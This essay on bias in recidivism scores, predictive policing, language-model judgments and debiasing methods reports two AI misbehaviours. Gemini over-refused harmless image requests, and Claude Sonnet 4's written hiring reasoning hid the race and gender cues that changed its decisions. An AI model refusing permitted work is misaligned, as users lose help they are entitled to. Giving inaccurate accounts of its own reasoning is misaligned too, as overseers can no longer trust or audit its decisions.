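A recidivism score estimates how likely someone is to offend again within a set period, often two years. Like a credit score, it comes from a model fitted to past cases. The model predicts a new arrest or conviction from facts such as age and earlier convictions, and gives each defendant a number or a category such as "high risk".

At a bail hearing, a recidivism score can help a judge decide whether to release someone before trial and on what terms. At sentencing, it can affect whether the person goes to prison and for how long. Parole boards use scores to decide on early release. Ezzell lists using recidivism scores to set sentence length as a harm whose legal status is uncertain.

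Most of these instruments are simpler than the word "AI" suggests. They mostly rely on older statistical methods, according to *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026). The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which US courts use before trial, adds up whole-number weights for nine factors. The instruments leave out race, but age carries some information about it because Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white ones. Leaving out sex can overstate women's risk.

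A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Six pretrial instruments in one systematic review had values between 0.64 and 0.73, so in about three of ten such pairs the person who does not reoffend has the higher score.

Two models with the same overall accuracy can rate the same person differently. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines this problem in RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. A prisoner's rating may therefore depend on which of several equally accurate models the developer happened to choose.

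### Arrests as a stand-in for offending

No one has a full record of who reoffends, so developers use new arrests or convictions instead. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Some people recorded as not reoffending have therefore committed offences that nobody traced to them. Police can also arrest people who have not reoffended.

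Gaps in arrest records matter most when the police catch one group more often than another. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups leave prison and 400 in each group reoffend. The police arrest 300 of the 400 in the first group, who live in a heavily patrolled area, and 200 of the 400 in the second, who live elsewhere. The records then show reoffending rates of 30 and 20 per cent, and a model that fits them perfectly will rate the first group as one and a half times as risky as the second.

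The same skew can enter again through the inputs to the prediction. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, point out that the number of prior convictions may reflect unequal policing and prosecution as much as criminal activity. Failure to appear in court is a more reliable outcome, because the court records it and it depends less on where the police patrol. But both outcomes are missing for defendants who stayed in jail, just as a bank has no repayment records for people it refused.

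### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a risk assessment sold by Northpointe (now called equivant), rates defendants from 1 to 10. Critics have described it as using 137 inputs, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of these concern a person's needs and do not affect the risk score.

In 2016 ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describe a questionnaire that most defendants answered when they were booked into jail. The investigation counted scores of 5 or more as high risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the main results, for 7,214 defendants:

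| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a high-risk label | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk label | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants. The company equivant "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a high-risk label meant much the same for Black and white defendants, because similar shares of those who received one went on to reoffend. The published error rates, combined with the reoffending rates in the data, imply that these shares were similar, at about 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants.

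ProPublica took everyone who had not reoffended and counted how many had been labeled high-risk, while Northpointe took everyone labeled high-risk and counted how many had reoffended. ProPublica's calculation matters to a defendant who will not reoffend and does not want to be jailed by mistake, and Northpointe's matters to a judge who must interpret a score without knowing what the defendant will do.

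### Why a score cannot meet both standards

Chouldechova showed that the two measures are tied together:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend despite a low-risk label, out of all who reoffend.
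- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people with a high-risk label among those who do not reoffend.

Suppose that a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both groups, so that a label means the same in each and the score misses the same share of reoffenders. Only the base rates differ. For 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
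| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, labelled high risk (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% |

A PPV of 0.6 means two wrong labels for every three correct ones, which gives the fourth row. Group A has more reoffenders, so it has more correct labels and proportionally more wrong ones. It also has fewer people who do not reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly labelled and the false-positive rate is higher. The false-positive rates can match only if the base rates are equal, the score produces no false positives, or PPV or FNR differs between the groups.

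In the Broward data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that the score would have to miss around 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffended to bring the Black false-positive rate down to the white one while keeping PPV equal. Letting PPV differ a little, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group, allows many more combinations of error rates, but a label would then not mean quite the same for everyone.

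The harm from this imbalance depends on what happens to people with high scores. If everyone labelled high-risk went to jail for 12 months and everyone else went free, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve an average of about 2.6 months more than white defendants (12 × (0.449 − 0.235)). If the label instead brought help with finding a job, the same imbalance would favour the Black defendants.

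### Unequal error rates and biased data

The formula holds whether or not the records are biased, so unequal false-positive rates do not prove that the training data were biased. Equal PPVs do not show that the data were unbiased either, because they are calculated from the same kind of arrests that the model learned to predict. In the example of the two patrolled areas, a score could pass Northpointe's test perfectly and still exaggerate the difference between the groups.

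*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) disputes that the base rates differ. It finds no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, and argues that race causes higher COMPAS scores rather than just correlating with them. If the true rates are equal, the conflict between the two standards comes from the records and would disappear with better ones. This is a serious objection to treating 51 and 39 per cent as facts about behaviour, but it does not help a court choose a cut-off today, because the court can check only recorded outcomes.

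Criminal history explains part of the racial gap in false positives. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black people as for white people. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. If the police had recorded a larger share of Black defendants' earlier offences than of white defendants', the adjustment would hide some of the unfairness.

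*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also made an error in assembling its two-year sample, which raised the calculated overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it lowers PPV but hardly changes the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the racial gap that ProPublica reported remains. Chouldechova's base rates come from the same data, so they are probably too high as well.

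### Effects on judges and incarceration

A biased score can harm a defendant only if someone acts on it. Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s to send low-risk, non-violent offenders to alternatives to prison. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, they compared otherwise similar people whose scores were just above or just below the cut-off. Those who just qualified for an alternative were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

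The scores therefore influenced judges. Sentences rose for people with high scores and fell for people with low ones, but there was no net change in incarceration among non-violent offenders. There was also no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Fewer than half of the defendants the instrument recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one. Young defendants scored high because of their age, but judges were often lenient with them because courts traditionally treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. In the journal version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) reported that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young.

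Racial gaps in sentencing did not change detectably across the state, although a moderate increase for Black defendants was possible within the margin of error. The gaps grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. One cause was that Black defendants had higher scores. The other, which an audit of the software alone would have missed, was that judges in those courts were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

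The strongest design is a randomised trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses one from Wisconsin, in which researchers tested the effect of giving judges the PSA at bail hearings. The judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond (a promise to return to court). The trial covered 1,891 cases, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation about 70 per cent of the time, but their rates of both kinds of error did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. This held across race and sex. The researchers also found that following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' own decisions did.

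Other evidence suggests that better predictions could help defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues. Judges had released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent nearly as often as people with a risk of 48 per cent. A machine-learning model could have cut crime (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent, while also reducing racial disparities. But the simulation assumed that the model's recommendations would be followed. In Virginia, where judges had the last word, such gains did not appear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had modest effects at most, and most of the good studies cover a few instruments in the United States.

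### How predictive policing feeds itself

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur or who will commit it, and police forces use the forecasts to direct patrols. If the forecasts are based on arrest data, the police help create the data used to direct their later patrols.

In a hypothetical city, the North and South districts each have 100 offences a month. The police have ten patrols, and each makes five arrests a month wherever it works. For historical reasons, six patrols work in the North and four in the South, so the records show 30 arrests in the North and 20 in the South. If software divides the patrols in proportion to arrests, it will keep sending six to the North and four to the South, and the North will keep recording more arrests even though both districts have the same number of offences.

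A department that moves patrols to the district with more arrests will make the error larger. If it moves one a month, all ten will be in the North after four months, with 50 arrests there and none in the South. The software's forecast that the North will have more arrests comes true every month, so checking forecasts against arrests does not reveal the error.

Real policing is less mechanical than this example. A tenth patrol in the same streets will probably find less than the first. Forecasts based on victims' reports weaken the feedback loop because those reports depend less on where patrols go. However, people who distrust the police may not report crimes, and drug offences seldom have a victim to report them. The example explains how the harm can arise, but measuring it in a real city requires that city's data.

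A resident of the North is more likely to have a prior arrest than someone in the South who behaved the same way. A recidivism score that counts prior arrests will therefore rate the northern resident as riskier at the next bail hearing.

### Dialect in hypothetical trials

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known evidence that a generative model might treat defendants unequally. The researchers tested 12 versions of five language models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) using paired texts that differ in the speaker's dialect instead of the name. The prompts never mention race. In one pair, the text in African American English begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the other begins "I am so happy".

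In the first experiment, the researchers told the models that the speaker was accused of an unspecified crime, gave the speaker's text as the only evidence, and measured whether "convicted" or "acquitted" was the more probable next word. "Convicted" was more probable in 68.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 62.1 per cent for standard English. In the second experiment, the speaker had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose between a life sentence and a death sentence. They chose death in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English, a relative increase of about a fifth. Every model family tested showed the pattern, except T5 in the murder experiment. T5 could not be tested in the first experiment because its vocabulary lacked the words "convicted" and "acquitted".

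The experiment forces the model to make a choice in order to expose an association with dialect, not to forecast what a court would do with a chatbot. A remark about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime, and a model that convicts more than 60 per cent of speakers on that basis is unfit for the task in any dialect. The evidence for the association is convincing because the paired texts had the same meaning in one version of the test, and the researchers found that a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling could not explain the results.

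The usual ways of improving models, making them larger and training them on human feedback, did not reduce the hidden prejudice. Larger models showed less prejudice when a prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, but more when only the dialect hinted at race. A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 found that training on human feedback made the open stereotypes more favourable but barely changed the hidden ones.

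Hofmann and colleagues trace the prejudice to pretraining corpora such as C4, which contain stereotypes about the dialect, including parodies of its speakers. Developers filter out open racism and train models to avoid it, but common feedback datasets have no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by retraining a model. Captions in LAION-400M also link crime with some groups more than others.

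Models' prejudice against speakers of African American English more likely comes from a stereotyped association than from the dialect's scarcity in the data. The larger models in the *Nature* study understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Scarcity could explain why models understand the dialect poorly, as *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that it makes up only 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major datasets.

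### Dialect tests on newer models

Later studies have tested dialect prejudice in newer models, but with ratings instead of verdicts. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, short texts in the two dialects with the same content. The models answered yes or no to questions about the text or its writer. The average differences were:

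| Question | Change in "yes" answers for African American English | Models with this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is this an educated speaker? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

On a question about prison, Llama 4 Maverick, an extreme case, answered yes for 22 per cent of the texts in African American English and none of those in standard English. Törnberg used only 15 pairs of introductions and 20 pairs of messages, and wrote the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so real speech might produce smaller or larger gaps. A low rating for professional tone is also partly a judgement about style, but the differences in the answers about anger and prison are harder to excuse.

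The same models slightly favoured Black names when rating whether someone was hireable. A court or police force that tested a model only by changing the name could therefore conclude that it was fair, or even biased in favour of Black people, and miss a large penalty for dialect.

Language models can show more dialect bias when they compare people side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and aggression. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised gap between the dialects was on average 52 per cent larger when the model was shown both tweets together. Labelling the dialects widened the gap further in two of the three models. Someone who asks a chatbot which of two witnesses sounds more credible would be asking for this riskier kind of comparison.

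The two studies show that dialect still affects how newer models respond. Neither repeats the hypothetical trials, so they do not show whether current models would convict speakers of African American English more often.

### Police reports

Some US police departments use software that transcribes body-camera audio and has a language model draft the officer's report from the transcript. Ezzell mentions such reports among the risky uses but gives no measured case of bias.

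Errors could enter during transcription or drafting. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with Black speakers, and Hofmann's group cites research on the mistranscription of African American English in criminal justice. The language model may then turn a garbled sentence into a fluent one, so the officer checking the draft doesn't notice the error. It could also use a harsher word than necessary, such as "agitated" instead of "upset". Such a report can influence a charge or a bail decision long before anyone calculates a recidivism score.

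A department could test for the problem by having actors record the same scene in both dialects, generating several drafts from each recording, and asking reviewers who are not told which dialect was used to mark factual errors and hostile wording. Keeping the audio and the first draft would let a defence lawyer find mistakes that the officer missed.

### Language models as risk assessors and judges

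Researchers have also used language models to predict whether defendants will reoffend. *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (2025) does this with two models and COMPAS records that state each defendant's race and sex. Unlike COMPAS itself, the models are given race as an input, so the test shows whether they use it.

*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) looks at written reasoning about the same kind of cases. One example chain of reasoning treats age, race and sex as neutral and concludes "low risk", while another cites supposed links between race and crime and concludes "high risk". These examples show that a defendant's rating could depend on which chain of reasoning the model happens to generate, but they were chosen to illustrate a method and do not measure how often this happens.

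The largest test of sentencing, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), started from 1,100 Chinese court documents and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity or the level of the court, to produce 177,100 versions. Sixteen language models each proposed a prison term. The researchers checked how often a change altered the sentence and whether it did so consistently in one direction. They found that the models were both inconsistent and biased, with stronger bias for demographic details than for others.

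Newer and larger models were not significantly fairer. Models whose sentences were closer to those of the real judges tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had also learned the judges' prejudices. If so, a court that chose a model for its agreement with past sentences could end up with a less fair one.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which should make no legal difference, and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied precedent correctly, and sympathy for the defendant did not affect its decisions, although it did affect the judges'. The experiment did not vary race or dialect, so a model could pass it and still treat two defendants differently because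 of how they speak.

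## Reducing the bias: what can be changed at each stage

A court that finds dialect bias in its chatbot can stop using it but usually cannot repair it. The developer can change the training data, the post-training or the model's internal states. Users control only which tasks they give the model, how they prompt it, and what they do with the output.

### Collecting missing data

If a group is scarce in the corpus, the developer can collect more data about it. In the example of the 1,000 wedding pictures, 20 came from India. To raise India's share to 17 per cent, the developer needs x new pictures, where

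(20 + x) / (1,000 + x) = 0.17.

The answer is about 180, nine times as many as the collection had. If all 180 came from one photographer in Delhi, the count would be right, but the model would draw much the same wedding every time.

Evidence from medicine suggests that extra data help less reliably than this arithmetic implies. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) tested predictive models, not generative ones, on intensive-care records. Adding patients from a racial group did not reliably improve predictions for that group. For most groups, carefully selecting the extra data and then adjusting the finished model's scores worked best. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that balance between groups is crucial in some cases and irrelevant in others, depending on how the model's internal representations separate the groups. Developers would benefit from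 trying a small batch of data before paying for a large collection, even where EU law requires them to look for gaps.

### Rebalancing and filtering the corpus

A developer without new data can show the model the existing pictures of Indian weddings more often. Using each of the 20 pictures ten times also brings their share to 17 per cent. But the model still learns from only 20 pictures, and it may memorise them.

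Developers can also change the training goal. Ordinary training minimises the average penalty, which can favour a large group at a small one's expense. Suppose the average penalty is 1.0 on 900 texts from group A and 3.0 on 100 texts from group B, or 1.2 overall. An update that lowers A's penalty to 0.9 and raises B's to 3.5 would count as an improvement in ordinary training, because the overall average falls to 1.16. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the penalty of the worst-off group instead, so the same update would not count as an improvement, because it raises B's penalty.

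Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) report in *Robust Debias* that fine-tuning BERT models with a version of this method reduced bias with little loss of performance. BERT is an older family of models that fill in missing words. The study's groups are kinds of text, such as sentences with gendered or religious words, so protecting the worst-off group does not in itself make the model treat women and men alike.

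Removing text has less predictable effects. When Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without particular sources, some bias scores fell and others rose. Filters for offensive words can also discard text by the people they are supposed to protect, as happened with the C4 dataset.

### Adding copies with the group swapped

In counterfactual data augmentation, software finds every sentence with a gendered word and adds a copy with the gender reversed:

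- Original: "The carpenter packed his tools and rang his wife."
- Copy: "The carpenter packed her tools and rang her husband."

In the carpenter example, adding a copy of each of the 95 gendered passages with "his" and "her" swapped brings the totals to 95 passages with "his", 95 with "her" and 5 with "their". The probability of "his" that gives the lowest penalty then falls from 80 to 49 per cent.

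*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested the method on small models, adding the copies before pretraining. The corpus grew by about 59 per cent. The models learned some features of language more slowly but nearly caught up with longer training, and their bias did not grow steadily as it did without the copies. To check whether the extra text alone was responsible, the researchers also trained models on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated. Performance dropped as much, but bias fell only slightly. Repeating the main experiment with other random seeds gave similar results.

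This is the most direct evidence that changing a pretraining corpus can reduce bias, but it doesn't establish how a model trained on trillions of words would respond. Swapping gendered words also creates nonsense ("he gave birth in May") and false history, unless the software recognises such sentences. If first names are left unchanged, the stereotypes attached to them remain. The method is harder to apply to dialect, caste and disability, because there is no short list of words to swap.

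### Post-training

Post-training can teach a model to prefer different answers without changing the corpus. Xu, He and colleagues (2025) used pairs of sentences for this in *BiasFreeBench*. For the opening "The physicist was getting ready to go to work", the preferred continuation describes a young woman with perfect vision, and the rejected one describes an older white man with glasses. Fine-tuning used only the preferred sentences, and preference training used both.

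The study compared four training methods with four kinds of prompt on seven models. The short questions came from BBQ and lacked the evidence needed to answer them. The conversations had five turns, and only the last reply counted. These are some of the scores, in per cent, where higher means less bias:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, short questions | Qwen2.5 7B, short questions | Llama 3.1 8B, conversations |
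|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 52 | 44 | 77 |
| Fine-tuning | 52 | 44 | 82 |
| Preference training | 59 | 43 | 83 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for harmful answers | 46 | 39 | 89 |
| Subtracting a "bias vector" from the weights | 83 | 65 | 81 |
| Prompt: warning about bias | 53 | 47 | 89 |
| Prompt: revise the first answer | 83 | 58 | 83 |
| Prompt: rewrite the question first | 96 | 81 | 79 |
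| Prompt: reason step by step to avoid bias | 83 | 87 | 94 |

The researchers trained a copy of the model to give biased answers, then subtracted the resulting change in weights, called the bias vector, from the original model's weights. This reduced bias on short questions more than the other training methods did, but it also damaged the model. Llama's accuracy fell from 94 to 60 per cent on a two-choice reasoning test, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

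The scoring makes some of these figures hard to interpret. One question describes a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair, then asks which is productive. The prompt offers only those two answers, so random choices would score about 50, and six of the seven models started between 44 and 54. Choosing the wheelchair user counts as unbiased, as does refusing to guess. A model that always chose the wheelchair user would score 100, so the benchmark cannot detect overcorrection.

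### Instructions in the prompt

Prompts mostly worked better than training in that comparison, and trying them takes almost no resources. But when models rewrote the question first, they sometimes changed its meaning, especially in long conversations.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a more serious weakness. They gave models real résumés from IT workers, with the names changed to suggest different races and genders, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With simple prompts, interview rates barely differed by race or gender.

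The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When they used text from Meta, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

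Deleting the praise for diversity from Meta's text made little difference, although that praise had been a possible explanation for the direction of the racial gap. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10 per cent of candidates.

The two studies probably disagree because telling a model to avoid bias pushes it towards "I can't tell", which is a safe answer to a BBQ question but is not allowed when a recruiter asks for a yes or no. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But the prompts in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit did not describe the company's culture or limit how many candidates could be selected, so GPT-5.4-mini's tiny gaps in that audit do not show that it would pass this harder test. An employer should repeat its own paired test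 whenever somebody edits the prompt.

### Gemini's historical pictures

Prompts can also overcorrect in image generators. According to Smith and colleagues, some systems automatically add a random attribute to a neutral job title, so that "an engineer" becomes "a Latino engineer". This makes the pictures more varied, but the model still associates engineers with white men.

Attempts to reduce bias can go wrong. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot responded to requests for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 with Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It also depicted America's founders as people of colour and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February.

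The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, explained in a blog post that two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where showing one was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan defended the original aim, since people worldwide use Gemini and someone who asks for football players may well want a variety, but he said that a user who asks for a white veterinarian or a Black teacher should get one.

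Historical prompts exposed the fault because they limit who can appear even when they don't name a race. For "a doctor", a picture of almost anyone would be plausible. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention race either, but far fewer people would fit the date and the uniform. A rule that checks only whether the user has named a race treats the two prompts alike. Google did not publish the exact mechanism, so it is unclear how much of the error came from words added to the prompt and how much from training. In August 2024, Google began letting Gemini draw people again with a newer image model, at first for paying users.

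Counting the people shown for neutral job titles would not have revealed this failure, and the model might have scored better because of it. Developers therefore need to test prompts where varied output would be wrong, as well as prompts where variety is lacking.

### Editing the model's internal activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove race and gender from the model's internal processing. As a language model reads a text, each layer passes on activations, long lists of numbers that represent what it has read so far. If names typical of two groups shift those numbers in a consistent direction, software can cancel the shift. The edit has four steps:

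1. Run the model on texts that signal each group and average the activations at every layer. Call the two averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives u, the direction in which the two groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
4. While the model reads a real application, move each activation v to the midpoint along u, and leave everything else in place: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

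Suppose that at some layer the average position along u is 6 for white-sounding names and 2 for Black-sounding ones, so the midpoint is 4. The edit moves an application at 5.5 and another at 2.5 to 4. They no longer differ along u when they reach the next layer, but that layer still receives the information about skills and experience that lies in other directions. The researchers made the edit for race and gender at every layer and every position in the text.

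In the four open-weight models tested, the gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The directions came from a set of artificial scenarios but also worked on real résumés. They even reduced a gap that arose when a résumé didn't state the applicant's race but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black university. On a broad test of knowledge, the models' scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

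This is the most convincing result for any single remedy in hiring, because the edit still worked in conditions where the prompts failed. However, most customers of a commercial chatbot cannot reach its activations, so the provider would have to make the edit. The experiment covered only Black and white, male and female candidates, and it left out full job descriptions. Setting the positions to zero instead of the midpoint stopped the Gemma 3 models from giving valid answers, which shows how easily such an edit can break a model. The edit also removes only differences that lie along a straight line, so information the model stores in a more complicated way could still influence a decision.

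### Checks on the output

The last chance to catch a bias is after the model has answered. In BiasFreeBench, asking Llama to review its own answer raised its score from 52 to 83, but this check only works if the bias is visible in the answer.

In hiring, a model's written reasoning often doesn't reveal its bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned either. In other tests with biased results, a second model checked the explanations and found no mention of race or gender.

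A better check is for the employer to run each application again under a different name and send any with conflicting results to a person. The average pymetrics position has 2,404 applicants. If 5 per cent of them got conflicting results, a recruiter would have to read about 120 applications, which would take two hours at a minute each. The recruiter should not see either recommendation, because people often adopt a model's bias. This check still misses proxies that stay the same in both versions, such as a college or a dialect.

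Adjusting the scores themselves is legally risky. If one group scores lower, the company could add points or lower the cut-off for that group, but it would then be treating people differently because of race or sex. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to do this with employment tests.

### Pretraining or post-training?

Yahia and colleagues studied training checkpoints and concluded that developers must act during pretraining to remove bias effectively. Hiring audits seem to contradict this, because the direction of the bias reversed between generations of models, and Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to post-training.

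Other audits found bias in the same direction. Across three tasks, Arcuschin and colleagues detected 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. They suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but point out that testing this properly would require comparing a base model with its post-trained version.

Two studies have compared models before and after post-training for bias in hiring, and they only partly agree. Wang and colleagues found that post-training greatly increased the advantage of women and Black candidates. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten pairs of models on 76 mostly graduate occupations and found that post-training shifted results towards Black and female candidates by only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Two models accounted for nearly all the shift on race, because their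 base versions had disadvantaged Black candidates by about 7 points and post-training removed that gap.

After post-training, the models were 3.6 points less likely to choose an older applicant, and eight of the ten moved in that direction. This was the clearest change, and Wang's group did not test for it. The models' choices also became more alike, with at least nine of the ten preferring the rival candidate in 17.3 per cent of cases, compared with 5.6 per cent for the base models. Much of that increase probably came from better recognition of weak applications, but the post-trained rate was 20.1 per cent for older applicants and 14.5 per cent for younger ones.

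The two studies may have reached different results on race because they used different methods. Wang's group stated each candidate's race, whereas Bone's group indicated it through names and made the model choose between two candidates. Both studies still show that post-training can change a model's hiring decisions.

Yahia's group measured word preferences instead, which can stay the same while decisions change. Suppose the odds that a base model makes a secretary female are 8 to 1, and the odds for a carpenter are 1 to 100. Post-training triples both, to 24 to 1 and 3 to 100. Counting the women would show a large change. But the odds for the secretary are still 800 times those for the carpenter, so comparing the two jobs would show no change. Gadhia and colleagues observed roughly this pattern in OLMo 3.

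The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that debiasing must happen in pretraining. Yahia's group did not test pretraining changes, and the swapped copies in the BabyLM experiment worked only on small models. Developers have reason to start with the corpus if they want to weaken the association itself. If they want equal hiring decisions, they can change those in post-training, but they have to check age and disability as well as race and sex, since post-training seems to have worsened results for older and disabled candidates.

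### Models that learn from other models

Developers increasingly train models on text and pictures that other models generated, which can pass on a bias and strengthen it. Suppose 30 per cent of the engineers in a set of real pictures are women, and a model trained on them exaggerates the skew as a chatbot does at a temperature of 0.5. Women will then make up 16 per cent of the engineers in the pictures it generates. If the next model learns only from those pictures, its share will be 3 per cent. If half of its training data are the original pictures, the share will be 8 per cent, and if later models use the same mixture, it will settle at about 4 per cent. Keeping real data in the mixture stops women from disappearing, but to restore the original 30 per cent the developer must correct the generated pictures before training on them.

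According to *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), a model can acquire a bias against a group from model-generated stories or code that never mention the group. Searching the data for offensive passages, for example with a word filter, would miss this. The developer should therefore record which model produced each part of the data and run paired tests on the new model, even if the data look harmless.

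### Matching the remedy to the harm

Ezzell lists 25 mitigation practices for the Future of Privacy Forum, divided into development, deployment and later evaluation. The list is a useful reminder that testing has to continue after release. But most of the practices are audits, impact assessments and assignments of responsibility, which can find or document a bias but do not reduce it. Only one, in which developers ensure that models do not use proxies, would change the training data. No one can guarantee that for a language model, because it can infer race from a dialect or a college.

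The list is also weak on appeals. Its deployment measures include alternative review procedures for people legally entitled to reasonable accommodations, such as some disabled applicants, but someone whom a chatbot has marked down because of their name needs a second review just as much. To reduce several of the harms in the table, the organisation has to change how it uses the system, because fairer training data would do little.

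| Harm | Cause | Would a better corpus help? | What else to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of opportunity | A chatbot shortlists people differently by name | Perhaps, but post-training also shapes the decisions | Test the real prompt, edit activations where possible, and let rejected applicants ask for a fresh human review |
| Loss of opportunity | Many employers reuse one test result for months | No | Allow retests and limit reuse |
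| Economic loss | A lender has few repayment records for a group | Yes, but the lender must first make loans to that group | Have a person review refusals near the cut-off |
| Economic loss | A language model reacts to race or neighbourhood | Not reliably | Use the model only to extract facts, and leave the lending decision to a tested scoring system and a loan officer |
| Social harm | An image generator shows only men as doctors | Yes, especially balanced pictures and captions | Vary the people where the prompt leaves them open, and test historical prompts separately |
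| Social harm | A news feed follows the reader's past clicks | No | Correct for what the feed showed, and let readers switch off personalisation |
| Loss of freedom | A risk score learns from unequal arrests | More arrest records would repeat the problem | Predict missed court dates instead, use scores to offer support, and let defendants challenge them |
| Loss of freedom | Software misreports a dialect in a police report | Partly, through better speech recognition | Keep the recording and first draft for the defence, and do not let a model judge credibility |
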